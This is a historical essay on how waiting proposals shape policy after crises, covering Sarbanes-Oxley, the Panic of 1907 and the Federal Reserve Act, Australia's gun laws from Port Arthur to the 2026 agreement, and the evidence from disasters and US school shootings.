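The counts are stronger evidence about whether the provisions would work than about how careful Congress was. Romano concedes that much of the research was not available in 2002. Most American companies had only begun disclosing their auditors' fees the year before, under Levitt's rule, so researchers had barely started using the figures. But Congress did have the panel's report and several studies of audit committees, and should have discussed them.

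The studies were also poorly suited to detecting the rare, enormous frauds that Congress feared most, like those at Enron and WorldCom, because many of them measured small distortions in the accounts of ordinary companies. Finding no link on average suggests that a ban on consulting would do little for most audits, but it does not rule out that consulting sometimes contributes to a huge fraud.

Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, largely agrees with Romano about the process. Clark describes some of the reforms as "taken off the shelf" and modified, and finds the research on the most expensive ones, those on audits and independent directors, inconclusive or negative. But Clark thinks the Act's disclosure rules would probably do good. The most promising studies were about giving shareholders more power over managers, which the reforms barely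 did. If Clark is right, the proposals with the most persistent advocates did not have the best evidence.

The SEC Historical Society rejects the charge that Congress wrote the Act hastily, arguing that it reflected thirty years of inquiries. The Society's account relies heavily on the recollections of people who worked on the bill, but Gramm, who opposed much of the bill, also praised the hearings. However, the Senate committee heard no business witnesses and never held a hearing on the bill's text.

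Gramm himself argued that the new board should decide which services to ban, because a regulator can correct a mistake more easily than Congress can. He gave the example of a small company in Texas whose auditor could no longer help it choose a bookkeeper. The law applied to more than 16,000 companies, but the board could grant exemptions only case by case. Gramm proposed an amendment letting the board exempt small businesses from the ban, but withdrew it as part of a deal to end the debate.

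### The replies and the costs

Robert Prentice and David Spence, professors at the University of Texas, replied to Romano in 2007 that Congress had drawn on decades of debate, and that the research, including newer studies, supported the provisions better than Romano had said. John Coates of Harvard Law School argued the same year that the oversight board and the internal control rules could reduce fraud and make accounts more reliable. He accepted that the benefits were hard to measure, but pointed out that the costs were already falling.

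Section 404 caused many of those costs. In a January 2004 survey, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help with the internal control rules. Companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200, roughly fifteen times as much in proportion to revenue. Only ten small companies replied, and some of the spending was for setting up new systems. Still, the figures support Gramm's worry about applying the same rules to companies of every size. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the requirement that an auditor report on their controls.

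Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014. They found that the Act's costs had been substantial, especially for smaller companies, but had fallen over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved after 2002, but the studies could not establish that the Act was the reason. Nor had they proved that the Act drove foreign companies away from American stock exchanges. Overall, Coates and Srinivasan judged the research inconclusive on whether the Act had done more good than harm, which undercuts Romano's harshest conclusions.

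Romano's article did not cover the oversight board, which the House voted to abolish in May 2025 as part of a budget bill that would have given the board's work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision did not qualify for the procedure that protects budget bills from a filibuster, and the Senate dropped it.

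## The Panic of 1907 and the Federal Reserve Act

The Federal Reserve Act, which created the American central bank, became law on 23 December 1913, more than six years after the banking panic that prompted it. Congress had no agreed plan in 1907, whereas the Senate had a bill ready when WorldCom's fraud came out in 2002. After the panic, Congress passed a temporary law and ordered a study, and in 1910 six men secretly wrote a plan. The plan's sponsors then lost power, but their opponents used much of it in the Federal Reserve Act.

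The temporary law went unused for six years. In August 1914 it helped prevent another panic, before the new Federal Reserve banks had opened.

### A panic outside the clearing house

On 16 October 1907 two speculators, Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, failed in an attempt to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from banks connected with them. The New York Clearing House, a private association through which the city's main banks settled payments, examined those that were members, declared them solvent and lent them money. Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* describes how the runs then spread to trust companies. Trusts took deposits as banks did, but held only about 5 per cent of them in cash, compared with 25 per cent at national banks.

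Most trusts did not belong to the clearing house. On 21 October it refused a loan for the Knickerbocker Trust, which stopped paying depositors the next day after losing nearly $8 million. The interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5 to 70 per cent that day and reached 100 per cent two days later. The banker J. P. Morgan raised emergency money for other trusts and for the stock exchange. On 26 October the clearing house began issuing certificates that its members could use instead of cash to pay each other, and the banks restricted withdrawals.

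Banks had no quick way to obtain more currency. They could issue their own notes only by depositing US government bonds as security, and the supply of bonds was limited. Country banks also kept much of their reserves on deposit in New York, where the big banks lent the money to stockbrokers. When many country banks tried to withdraw their deposits at once, the New York banks could not pay them all. This account follows Humpage (2023), *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*.

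The panics of 1873 and 1893 had exposed much the same weakness but had not led to a central bank. Moen and Tallman (1999) point out that output fell less after 1907 than after some earlier panics, so the depth of the recession does not explain why reform followed the 1907 panic. They argue that New York bankers came to see the value of a central bank because the trouble centred on firms outside their association.

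### A stopgap and a study

Republicans wanted to respond to the panic before the 1908 presidential election but knew that full reform would take longer. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 30 May 1908, named after Senator Nelson Aldrich and Representative Edward Vreeland, let national banks form regional "currency associations". A bank could pledge business loans or local government bonds to its association and receive emergency notes. The Act capped the notes at $500 million and taxed them at an annual rate of 5 per cent in the first month, rising by one percentage point a month to 10 per cent, so that banks would return them quickly. The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1914.

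The Act also required the Treasury to print notes in advance for every national bank, worth half of the bank's capital. Lofthus, in *Protocols for Handling the Issuance and Redemption of Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency*, reports that the government altered nearly 10,000 printing plates and printed half a billion dollars in notes within about a year.

For six years no bank asked for emergency currency. The tax made it expensive, and William Ridgely, then Comptroller of the Currency, had warned in 1907 that issuing such notes would be "a confession of weakness". By late 1912 only 286 of more than 7,000 national banks had joined an association. The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Changes in the Banking and Currency System of the United States* (1913) called the associations "an entire dead letter" and the Act "a weak makeshift".

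The same Act set up the National Monetary Commission, a group of nine senators and nine representatives chaired by Aldrich, to study permanent reform. Its members and advisers travelled to Europe to meet central bankers, and it published a long series of books. It had cost $207,130 by May 1911. The House committee, which Democrats controlled by 1913, found "practically nothing of original value" in the books. That verdict was partisan, but Humpage also thinks the commission's research had little direct influence on the Federal Reserve. Unlike the homeland security commission of 2001, which devised its own proposal, this commission endorsed a plan that Aldrich had obtained elsewhere.

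### The duck hunt at Jekyll Island

By the autumn of 1910 Aldrich wanted a central bank but had no written plan for one. He invited five men to a private club on Jekyll Island, Georgia. Three were New York bankers: Henry Davison of J.P. Morgan, Frank Vanderlip of National City Bank, and Paul Warburg, a German-born partner at Kuhn, Loeb who was an authority on European banking. The others were Piatt Andrew, an economist at the Treasury, and Aldrich's secretary, Arthur Shelton.

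Aldrich knew that these connections with Wall Street could ruin the bill's chances. Richardson and Romero write in *The Meeting at Jekyll Island* that he disguised the trip as a duck hunt and told the men to board his private railway car one at a time. They used only first names so the staff would not identify them. They agreed that one institution should hold the banks' reserves and supply currency, but needed more than a week to settle the details.

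Aldrich then fell ill, so Vanderlip and another banker, Benjamin Strong, prepared the plan for Congress. Aldrich presented it to his commission in January 1911 without telling the members how it had been written. A year later the commission sent it to Congress, with minor changes, as a report and a draft bill.

The plan proposed a National Reserve Association, owned by the banks, with fifteen regional branches. Its main purpose was to let banks turn sound loans into cash. Suppose a bank had lent a merchant money for two months to buy goods, and its depositors suddenly wanted currency. The bank could give its branch the merchant's written promise to repay, and the branch would advance the money, less interest, issuing new notes if necessary. Once the merchant sold the goods and repaid the loan, the bank could repay the branch, and the extra notes could go out of circulation. The amount of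 currency would depend on the needs of trade instead of the supply of government bonds.

The emergency currency of 1908 worked on a similar principle. But under the Aldrich plan, banks could borrow this way as part of ordinary business, so borrowing would be less likely to alarm depositors.

### Why Congress shelved the plan

Democrats took control of the House in 1911, before the commission had a bill ready. Aldrich was leaving the Senate, and the high tariff he had pushed through in 1909 had made him deeply unpopular with Democrats and progressive Republicans. Senator Theodore Burton, another member of the commission, introduced its bill, but the Senate Finance Committee never formally considered it.

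Critics of the Aldrich bill objected mainly that bankers would run the institution it proposed. Member banks would choose nearly all its directors, and larger banks would have more votes in the branches. The president would have to appoint its governor from a list the bankers supplied. In 1912 the Democratic platform opposed the bill by name and promised protection from "what is known as the Money Trust". Woodrow Wilson won the presidency that November, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

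They did not object to the plan's basic purpose. The House committee later called the bill's technical aims "desirable", though it listed eight objections to the bill, at least four of them about the power of bankers or large banks.

### What the Democrats changed

Carter Glass, a Virginia congressman who would soon chair the House banking committee, had begun work on a bill before Wilson was elected. Glass distrusted both Wall Street and the federal government, and at first proposed fifteen to twenty independent regional banks, run by local bankers under light supervision. Wilson wanted a stronger central authority. William Jennings Bryan, the party's leading progressive, and Robert Owen, who chaired the Senate banking committee, wanted the government in charge. Wilson brokered a compromise in which a government board oversaw regional banks owned by their member banks.

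The table compares the result with the Aldrich plan.

| | Aldrich plan | Federal Reserve Act |
|---|---|---|
| National control | Directors mostly chosen by banks | Board of two senior officials and five presidential appointees |
| Regional structure | One association with 15 branches | 8 to 12 separate Reserve Banks (12 in practice) |
| New notes | Issued by the association | Obligations of the US government, issued through the Reserve Banks |
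| Membership | Voluntary for all banks | Compulsory for national banks, optional for state banks and trusts |
| Interest rate on loans to banks | The same nationwide | Set by region, subject to the board's approval |

Bankers kept a good deal of influence under the Act. Member banks elected six of the nine directors of each Reserve Bank, although three of the six could not be bankers. According to the Business History Conference's *Co-Creation*, national banks also lobbied for some of the powers that let state banks and trusts compete with them.

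Richardson and Romero write that the Act's technical details closely resembled the Aldrich plan's and that the major differences were political. That is broadly right, but the Act and the plan also treated bank reserves differently. The Aldrich plan would have let country banks keep part of their reserves in New York, as they had before the panic. Under the Act, after a three-year transition, member banks had to keep their required reserves in their own vaults or at a Reserve Bank. The Democrats therefore dealt more directly with one of the main weaknesses the panic had exposed.

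### Warburg against Glass

In the 1920s an edition of the papers of Edward House, Wilson's closest adviser, gave House much of the credit for the Act. Glass replied in a series of newspaper articles and then in a memoir, *An Adventure in Constructive Finance* (1927). In the memoir he wrote that it was "not especially important" to establish exactly who the Act's author was, but he claimed credit for the key ideas.

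Others disputed this. In a letter to the *New York Evening Post*, the economist Edwin Seligman defended Warburg's role, according to JTA's *Paul Warburg Deserves High Honor for U.S. Currency Reform*. Samuel Untermyer, a former lawyer for the House committee, called Glass's account a "work of imagination" and gave more credit to Owen. In 1930 Warburg published a two-volume history that compared the Aldrich bill with the Democrats' bill line by line. A biography of Aldrich published that year confirmed the Jekyll Island meeting, which a journalist had reported in 1916 to little notice.

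Glass had a reasonable answer to the charge of copying ideas. His committee's 1913 report had pointed out that the Aldrich bill contained little new, and that Representative Charles Fowler and the banking writer Maurice Muhleman had proposed similar schemes. Many other plans were in circulation, and the St. Louis Fed recounts that Glass called his committee the graveyard for bills. Two drafters working from these plans could easily have arrived at similar systems.

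But shared ideas would not explain long passages of matching text. Humpage, following the economist Elmus Wicker, concludes that the Act incorporated much of the Aldrich plan, "often verbatim". The drafters also had clear ways to borrow from the plan. Glass, Owen and their staffs consulted Warburg directly, and the committee reported that it had searched the Aldrich bill and its rivals for features worth keeping.

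Morris (2015), in *The Fed's Paternity*, thinks there is a good case for calling either Warburg or Glass the father of the Federal Reserve. Warburg has the stronger claim to the technical design, and Glass to the regional structure and to getting a bill through Congress. Government control at the top came mainly from Wilson, Bryan and Owen.

### The emergency currency of 1914

When war broke out in Europe in late July 1914, investors there began selling American shares and bonds and taking the proceeds home in gold. American banks faced a loss of gold and a rush by frightened depositors at the same time. The Reserve Banks did not open until 16 November. The 1908 law would have expired in June, but the Federal Reserve Act had extended it for a year to cover the gap.

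William McAdoo, Wilson's Treasury secretary, asked the New York Stock Exchange to close on 31 July, which made it harder for foreigners to sell. On 4 August about twenty mail trucks delivered $40 million to $50 million in emergency notes to the Treasury's New York office, and banks received the first notes that day. Congress amended the law the same day, doubling the limit to $1 billion and cutting the tax. The old limit would have been high enough, so the lower tax probably mattered more.

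The stockpile of notes printed in advance let the Treasury start at once and announce on 31 July that $500 million was ready. However, the Treasury had prepared notes for each bank separately, and most of the stock belonged to banks that never asked for any. The large city banks needed far more than their share, so the government had to print about $300 million in a hurry.

The Treasury issued $386 million of the notes between 4 August 1914 and 12 February 1915, with no more than $363 million in circulation at any time. Banks began returning them in large amounts in October, and some had never put theirs into circulation. By mid-February less than 10 per cent remained outstanding. By 1 July 1915 banks had retired all but about $172,000, which was owed by a failed bank in Pennsylvania.

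There was no general panic, and the banks kept paying depositors in cash. Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, calculates that the money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent from August to October 1914, whereas it shrank at a rate of 11.6 per cent in the last three months of 1907. Silber considers the contrast suggestive but not conclusive, because closing the stock exchange also helped.

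As further evidence, Silber cites McAdoo's announcement on the evening of 11 June 1913 that any qualifying bank could have emergency currency. No bank applied, but railroad shares rose more than 2.5 per cent the next day, their largest gain in the first half of that year. The rise suggests that the offer reassured investors. But McAdoo was also signalling that the new administration would act if its tariff cuts caused trouble, so investors may have been responding to either message or both.

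The law's one large gap was that it gave no direct help to trust companies, where the worst runs of 1907 had taken place. Only national banks could join the currency associations, and in 1914 the Treasury turned away a state bank in Texas that wanted to join. National banks could lend to trust companies, but they had been slow to do so in 1907.

Congress let the law expire on 30 June 1915, although the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle* had argued for keeping it. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later suggested that emergency currency could have stopped the banking crisis of late 1930. Silber finds this plausible because banks could have obtained notes as a right, whereas the Reserve Banks could refuse to lend. Roosevelt's officials returned to a similar idea with the emergency currency of March 1933.

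### When the sponsors lose power

Aldrich and the bankers lost the part of their plan that would have given them control, because the Democrats had campaigned against it. The method of turning loans into currency survived because few people in either party objected to it. The Democrats could adopt it without supporting Aldrich, though they then had a reason to play down where the text came from.

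Without the Jekyll Island draft, the Democrats would probably still have created some kind of reserve system. They had promised banking reform and could have started from Fowler's and Muhleman's plans. The draft mainly saved them work on technical clauses, and perhaps spared them some mistakes. The process was still slow, since the House committee reported working on the bill for about sixteen months.

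The Republicans' long campaign may have mattered more than the text they drafted. The House committee found "a well-defined sentiment in favor of a central bank" among bankers and attributed this to the National Monetary Commission. This is close to what Kingdon meant by "softening up." Bankers who had accepted the principle of a central institution had less reason to fight the whole bill, even though many disliked government control.

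The 1908 law was easier for the Democrats to take over than the Aldrich plan because it was already in force. They only had to extend its expiry date, and McAdoo could use it in 1914. The Aldrich plan was still an unfinished bill, so someone had to carry its contents into a new draft. Unlike Aldrich, Warburg could do this because politicians in both parties respected his technical knowledge. Wilson later chose him for the first Federal Reserve Board, according to *Paul Warburg's Crusade to Establish a Central Bank in the United States* (Whitehouse, 1989).

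## Australia's National Firearms Agreement of 1996

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with two semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Twelve days later, on 10 May, federal, state and territory police ministers adopted eleven resolutions on national gun rules, now called the National Firearms Agreement. The United States, by comparison, took six years to create a central bank after the Panic of 1907.

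Alpers (2017), in *Australian Gun Laws*, writes that the agreement's wording "delivered no major surprise" after a decade of similar recommendations. It was surprising, however, that every government had accepted it.

### What the ministers agreed

The Australasian Police Ministers' Council's *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996) records the agreement that every state and territory would ban automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns. Narrow exceptions covered the military, the police and some occupations. A farmer, for example, could have one low-powered semi-automatic rifle and one shotgun with a small magazine, but only if no other kind of gun would do the job.

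Anyone who wanted any type of gun would need a licence and a "genuine reason", such as membership of a shooting club or a landowner's permission to hunt. Self-defence would not count as a genuine reason. Applicants would wait at least 28 days for the licence, then at least another 28 for a separate permit to acquire each gun. The states would register every gun and link their registers.

Owners had twelve months to hand in banned guns for compensation based on each gun's value in March 1996. Every state used the same values, so owners could not get more money by taking their guns to another state.

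### Where the terms came from

In August and December 1987, gunmen killed fifteen people in two attacks in Melbourne. That December, the prime minister and the state premiers agreed to set up the National Committee on Violence, which included two police commissioners. Its 1990 report made detailed recommendations on guns, and most of the terms of the 1996 agreement resemble them.

| | Committee's report, 1990 | Ministers' resolutions, 1996 |
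|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Only for people with a specific need | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Reason for a licence | "Good reason" | "Genuine reason", excluding self-defence |
| Waiting period | 28 days for a licence | 28 days for a licence and for each gun |
| Registration | One computerised national registry | State registers, linked together |
| Private sales | Only through licensed dealers | Only through licensed dealers |
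| Handguns | Pistol-club members' guns stay at the club | Owners may keep them in a steel safe |
| Surrendered guns | Permanent amnesty, no payment | Twelve-month amnesty with compensation |

The 28-day wait is specific enough to suggest copying, but the number in both texts may come from an existing law, since the committee was building on licensing rules that some states already had.

Campaigners had promoted much the same list. The committee heard from Roland Browne of the Tasmanian Coalition for Gun Control, and Alpers lists the Coalition for Gun Control among the groups that backed the committee's recommendations in whole or in part. The coalition and the committee influenced each other, so it is hard to credit either with a particular clause.

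The resolutions quote a numbered paragraph of a "Commonwealth proposal", so federal officials also had a text ready for the meeting. But they could have written it after the massacre, since twelve days was long enough to turn the 1990 recommendations into a proposal.

The ministers' main addition was compensation. The committee had suggested only an amnesty, which might have been enough for unregistered guns but not for a ban on guns that people had bought legally. The ministers did less on handguns than the committee had wanted. After a pistol-club member killed two students at Monash University in Melbourne in 2002, governments agreed on tighter handgun rules and a second buyback.

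### Why the same ideas had failed

Australia's constitution gives the federal government control over imports but no general power over guns, so uniform laws needed the agreement of every state. After the 1987 shootings, Queensland and Tasmania would not agree. Barrie Unsworth, the Labor premier of New South Wales, reportedly predicted no reform until there was a massacre in Tasmania.

Unsworth proposed stricter laws for New South Wales anyway and lost the state election of March 1988 after a fierce campaign by gun owners. Politicians remembered the defeat as a warning. Labor probably lost some rural votes over guns, but it had governed the state for almost twelve years and might well have lost even if guns had not been an issue.

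The 1990 report made 138 recommendations, on subjects ranging from alcohol to smacking children, so governments had to divide their attention among them. In October 1991, two months after a gunman killed seven people in the Sydney suburb of Strathfield, a minister in Canberra said that working through them had been "a considerable task" for governments (ACT Hansard (1991)). When the police ministers met in 1996, New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania still had to set up registers covering all guns.

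### Eight parliaments and a tax

John Howard had been prime minister for seven weeks at the time of the massacre and had just won a large majority. His Liberal Party and its allies also governed every state and territory except New South Wales. Conservative premiers would have had strong reasons to side with gun owners against a Labor prime minister, but opposing Howard would have meant defying their own leader. Howard also threatened to hold a referendum on giving the federal government power over guns, and polls suggested it would pass.

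The agreement had no legal force. Six state and two territory parliaments had to enact it, and the heads of government promised to do so "in full", according to the Prime Minister of Australia (1996). Police ministers met again in July to settle the remaining details.

Federal money made this easier. Parliament raised the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps pay for public health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The increase paid for the compensation and the states' costs in running the scheme. Owners had surrendered about 640,000 guns when the buyback ended in September 1997, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Exposure Draft Legislation* (2026).

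The earlier work probably affected the agreement's content more than its timing. The gunman had used semi-automatic rifles, so governments would almost certainly have banned many of them that year even without any earlier report. But the nine governments probably could not have agreed in one day on storage, dealers' records, mail-order sales and waiting periods if their officials had not been discussing these for years.

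### The register that never arrived

Thirty years later, Australia has no national firearms register. The ministers planned to link the state databases through a police information exchange. They noted an "urgent need for funds" to upgrade the exchange but did not specify in their resolutions who would pay. A register needed permanent funding and cooperation from eight police forces, whereas the gun buyback was a one-time expense funded by its own tax.

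The idea revived only after another shooting, in December 2022, when two police officers and a neighbour were killed at Wieambilla in Queensland. A year later, the federal, state and territory leaders agreed to build the register. Work began in July 2024, and officials expect the register to be running by mid-2028.

Compliance with other terms also slipped. The University of Sydney's *Australia slipping backwards on National Firearms Agreement* (2017) reported an audit, led by Alpers, which found that no state or territory had ever fully complied, although the most important provisions were largely intact. In response to a later report, the Sporting Shooters Association said the states were "almost fully compliant" apart from the register. On both accounts, the central rules survived.

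Australians also bought more guns of the kinds that remained legal. *Gun control in Australia* (Chollet, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2025) counted more than four million guns, 25 per cent more than in 1996. But the population grew faster. The 1990 committee had estimated one gun for every four Australians, and by 2025 there was one for every seven.

### Did the agreement save lives?

The 1990 committee reported nearly 700 gun deaths a year, of which about 100 were homicides and the vast majority were suicides. According to the shooters' association's figures in Dubbo Photo News' *New report finds over four million guns owned nationwide*, the rate of gun deaths has fallen from 2.9 per 100,000 people in 1996 to about one. But the rate was already falling before Port Arthur, so researchers have tried to establish whether the agreement sped up the decline.

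In 2006, Simon Chapman, a public health professor who had campaigned for the laws, Alpers and others compared trends in gun deaths before and after the laws. Gun deaths had fallen by about 3 per cent a year from 1979 to 1996 and fell by about 6 per cent a year afterward. The change was statistically significant for suicides but not for homicides. Chapman's team repeated the comparison in 2016 with ten more years of data and found that gun deaths had fallen by about 5 per cent a year after 1996. By then, suicides and homicides without guns, which had been rising before 1996, were falling too. The team concluded that it could not tell whether the laws had caused the drop in gun deaths.

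In a 2007 study, Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who both had ties to shooting groups, compared gun deaths after the agreement with a projection of earlier trends. Gun suicides were lower than projected, but gun homicides were not. In 2010 the economists Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi looked for an abrupt break in the death rates without assuming when it had happened, and found none around the time of the agreement. But their method is poorly suited to detecting a gradual effect, and a buyback that lasted a year could easily have had one.

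Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared states instead the same year, and found that gun suicides fell most where owners had handed in the most guns per person. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, with no significant rise in other suicides. Their estimate for homicides was similar but much less precise. Comparing states is the most persuasive design, because a national trend such as better treatment for depression should affect every state and so shouldn't explain the differences between them. But there were only eight states and territories to compare, and an 80 per cent fall seems too large for a scheme that removed about one gun in five.

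The agreement probably reduced gun suicides, but its effect on homicides is unknown. Australia had only about 100 gun homicides a year before the agreement, so even a worthwhile reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Governments also changed the rules on ownership, storage and licensing at roughly the same time, so nobody can say which changes mattered.

Australia's record on mass shootings is the best-known part of the evidence, and American supporters of gun control cited it after the school shootings at Sandy Hook and Uvalde. Chapman's team counted thirteen attacks with at least five people killed in the eighteen years up to Port Arthur. The next was in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family. McPhedran and Baker pointed out in 2011 that New Zealand had also gone more than a decade without a mass shooting, although it had not banned the same guns.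 That comparison has looked weaker since 2019, when a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

### After Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed fifteen people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The prime minister and the state and territory leaders, who meet regularly as National Cabinet, met the next day. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2025) lists five options for new gun laws: finishing the gun register sooner, using criminal intelligence in licensing decisions, limiting how many guns one person may own, restricting open-ended licences and more types of gun, and requiring licence holders to be citizens.

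Ministers had promised the register in 1996. Limits on how many guns a person could own had also been proposed before, and Western Australia's took effect in March 2025. The Australia Institute's *Australia's Gun Ownership Scorecard*, which predates the other states' limits, reported that two people in suburban Sydney each owned more than 300 guns. Police said that one of the gunmen, a licensed owner of six guns, was not a citizen, so the citizenship rule seems to have been mainly a response to the attack.

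New South Wales acted first. Ten days after the attack, its parliament passed a law that limited most owners to four guns and farmers to ten, restricted several fast-firing designs, and made every licence holder join a gun club (NSW Government's *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament* (2025)). Tonkin (2026), in *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026*, a briefing for Victoria's parliament, says that Western Australia's law influenced the New South Wales one. A law already in force in another state makes a very good draft, and this one probably saved the drafters considerable time.

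The federal government published a bill on 13 January 2026 that combined gun measures with new hate speech offences. The opposition called it "unsalvageable" and the Greens refused to pass it as written. The government then split the bill in two, and both parts passed on 20 January. The gun law tightened import controls, set up background checks that use intelligence information, and provided for a national buyback.

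The national effort then slowed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had asked the states to agree on reforms by March and enact them by July. At a meeting on 9 January, police ministers declined to endorse the proposals as final, and the Northern Territory did not agree to all of them. Queensland passed a law with no limit on the number of guns a person can own. In Victoria, a former police chief's review recommended a limit of four guns for most owners. The Labor government rejected that limit but accepted all of the review's other recommendations.

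The buyback caused the most trouble. Howard's government had paid for the entire 1996 scheme, whereas Albanese wanted the states to pay half. Victoria said the federal government should fund all of it, and a South Australian minister contrasted this split with the full federal funding of 1996 (InDaily Queensland's *SA shoots down gun buyback scheme* (2026)). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory joined, and the territory held out until the federal government offered to pay 75 per cent. Western Australia had already run its own scheme, which collected 83,764 guns, almost a quarter of the state's total.

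The guns at issue also differed from those in 1996. They were mostly ordinary rifles and shotguns that the earlier agreement had left legal, and their owners had followed the rules for decades. Albanese lacked Howard's influence over the premiers, since even two Labor states refused to take part.

All nine governments signed an updated National Firearms Agreement on 26 August 2026. National Cabinet (2026) listed the main changes as shared criminal intelligence, the citizenship rule with some exceptions, and a ban on making 3D-printed guns. The list contains no limit on ownership, and the states may choose whether to hold a buyback. The measures that were kept would not require most existing owners to give anything up.

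The New South Wales buyback opened on 2 November. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reported that the rules on who could keep extra guns were still not final a week before the opening, and that owners in several northern towns could not hand any in until January. The state estimates that its new limits affect up to 274,000 guns. In the first month, people surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (Xinhua, 2026). The total may rise next year because the scheme now pays at most A$1,000 a gun but will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones from early 2027.

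## When a waiting proposal fails, passes late or passes without a crisis

In 1996 Australia's governments accepted gun rules that some of them had refused for almost a decade. Successes like this attract more attention than proposals that were ready before a crisis and still failed, but estimating how often preparation works requires counting both.

Suppose that old proposals exist before 90 of every 100 crises, and that governments pass a relevant law after one crisis in five whether or not they have a proposal. Preparation makes no difference in this example. Governments would pass 20 laws, 18 of them with a proposal waiting, and anyone who studied only those 20 might conclude that preparation was nearly essential.

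The successful cases include earlier failures, which help a little in judging whether a crisis gets a waiting proposal passed. The House's oil spill bills did not become law even after several large spills, and Congress refused wider wiretap powers in 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing. But Congress eventually acted on both subjects, so a fairer test needs disasters that changed little and proposals that passed without a disaster.

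### Earthquakes and hurricanes

*The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) traces a long series of laws to particular earthquakes but finds that hurricanes changed much less. The 1933 Long Beach earthquake led California to require safer school buildings, and the 1971 San Fernando earthquake led to laws on hospitals and on building near faults. Even the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City prompted California to pass laws. The exception among hurricanes was Andrew, which exposed shoddy construction in Florida in 1992. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake programme.

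Birkland's main explanation is that a large community of scientists and engineers kept pressing for earthquake reform between disasters, while the community working on hurricanes was small. That supports the case for preparation. But Birkland also lists other differences that would have had the same effect. Nobody can forecast earthquakes, so people dread them more. Large earthquakes kept hitting the same state, whereas hurricane damage was scattered. The remedies for earthquakes were mostly engineering, while those for hurricanes included unpopular limits on where people could build. So the comparison cannot show how much the experts contributed on their own.

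A disaster can also draw money away from the reform that experts want. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes how American officials concentrated on relief and rebuilding after each disaster and lost interest in preventing the next one. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main federal grant programme for prevention was less than 2 per cent of that on general disaster relief, and states could get these grants only after a disaster. Experts had lobbied for a programme that paid for prevention beforehand, but Congress did not create one until 2000, and then gave it little money.

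*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test, covering 85 countries. It compares the natural disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011 with later changes in its policies for reducing disaster risk. The study measured disasters by number, deaths, people affected and economic losses, relative to each country's own history. Most countries reported some progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not report more of it. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative.

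Governments scored their own progress on a five-point scale, so the data are rough. The scores also measure a government's whole programme, so a single important law might hardly change them. Nohrstedt and colleagues also didn't record which countries had proposals waiting. Their result still casts doubt on the assumption that a bad enough disaster will usually produce reform. Chile and Japan, for example, both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

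### Sandy Hook and Uvalde

American gun laws allow a closer comparison because Congress considered some of the same measures after two school shootings but passed a law only after the second.

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Federal law required licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers, but private sellers did not have to. According to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.2934 in Other Congresses*, Senator Charles Schumer of New York had already introduced a bill to change this in March 2011. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, attacked the bill that autumn in NRA-ILA's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Schumer Registration and Rights Denial Bill* (2011).

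Schumer introduced the bill again in 2013, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by 10 votes to 8, with every Republican opposed. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, then negotiated a narrower version to win over Republicans, covering sales at gun shows, online and through advertisements. On 17 April it received 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported it but voted no so that he could bring it back later. CBS News' *Background checks voted down; Senate gun bill in peril* (2013) reports that four Republicans voted for it and four Democrats besides Reid voted against.

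Brookings (2013) argued that the senators who voted no had followed interest groups instead of the public, which broadly supported the change. The lobby clearly mattered, but the proposal also didn't address how the Sandy Hook gunman got his guns. His mother reportedly owned them legally, so a check on private sales would not have stopped him. The NRA's lobbyist, Chris Cox, said that wider checks would not "keep our kids safe in their schools". Cox had an obvious interest in saying so, but supporters had no good answer for this shooting.

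Another proposal came closer to passing. Senator Patrick Leahy's amendment against gun trafficking and "straw purchases", in which one person buys a gun for another, received 58 votes, according to *Gun Control Legislation in the 113th Congress* (Krouse, 2014). A Republican alternative that would also have banned both practices received 52. Both proposals won the votes of a majority of senators, but neither passed.

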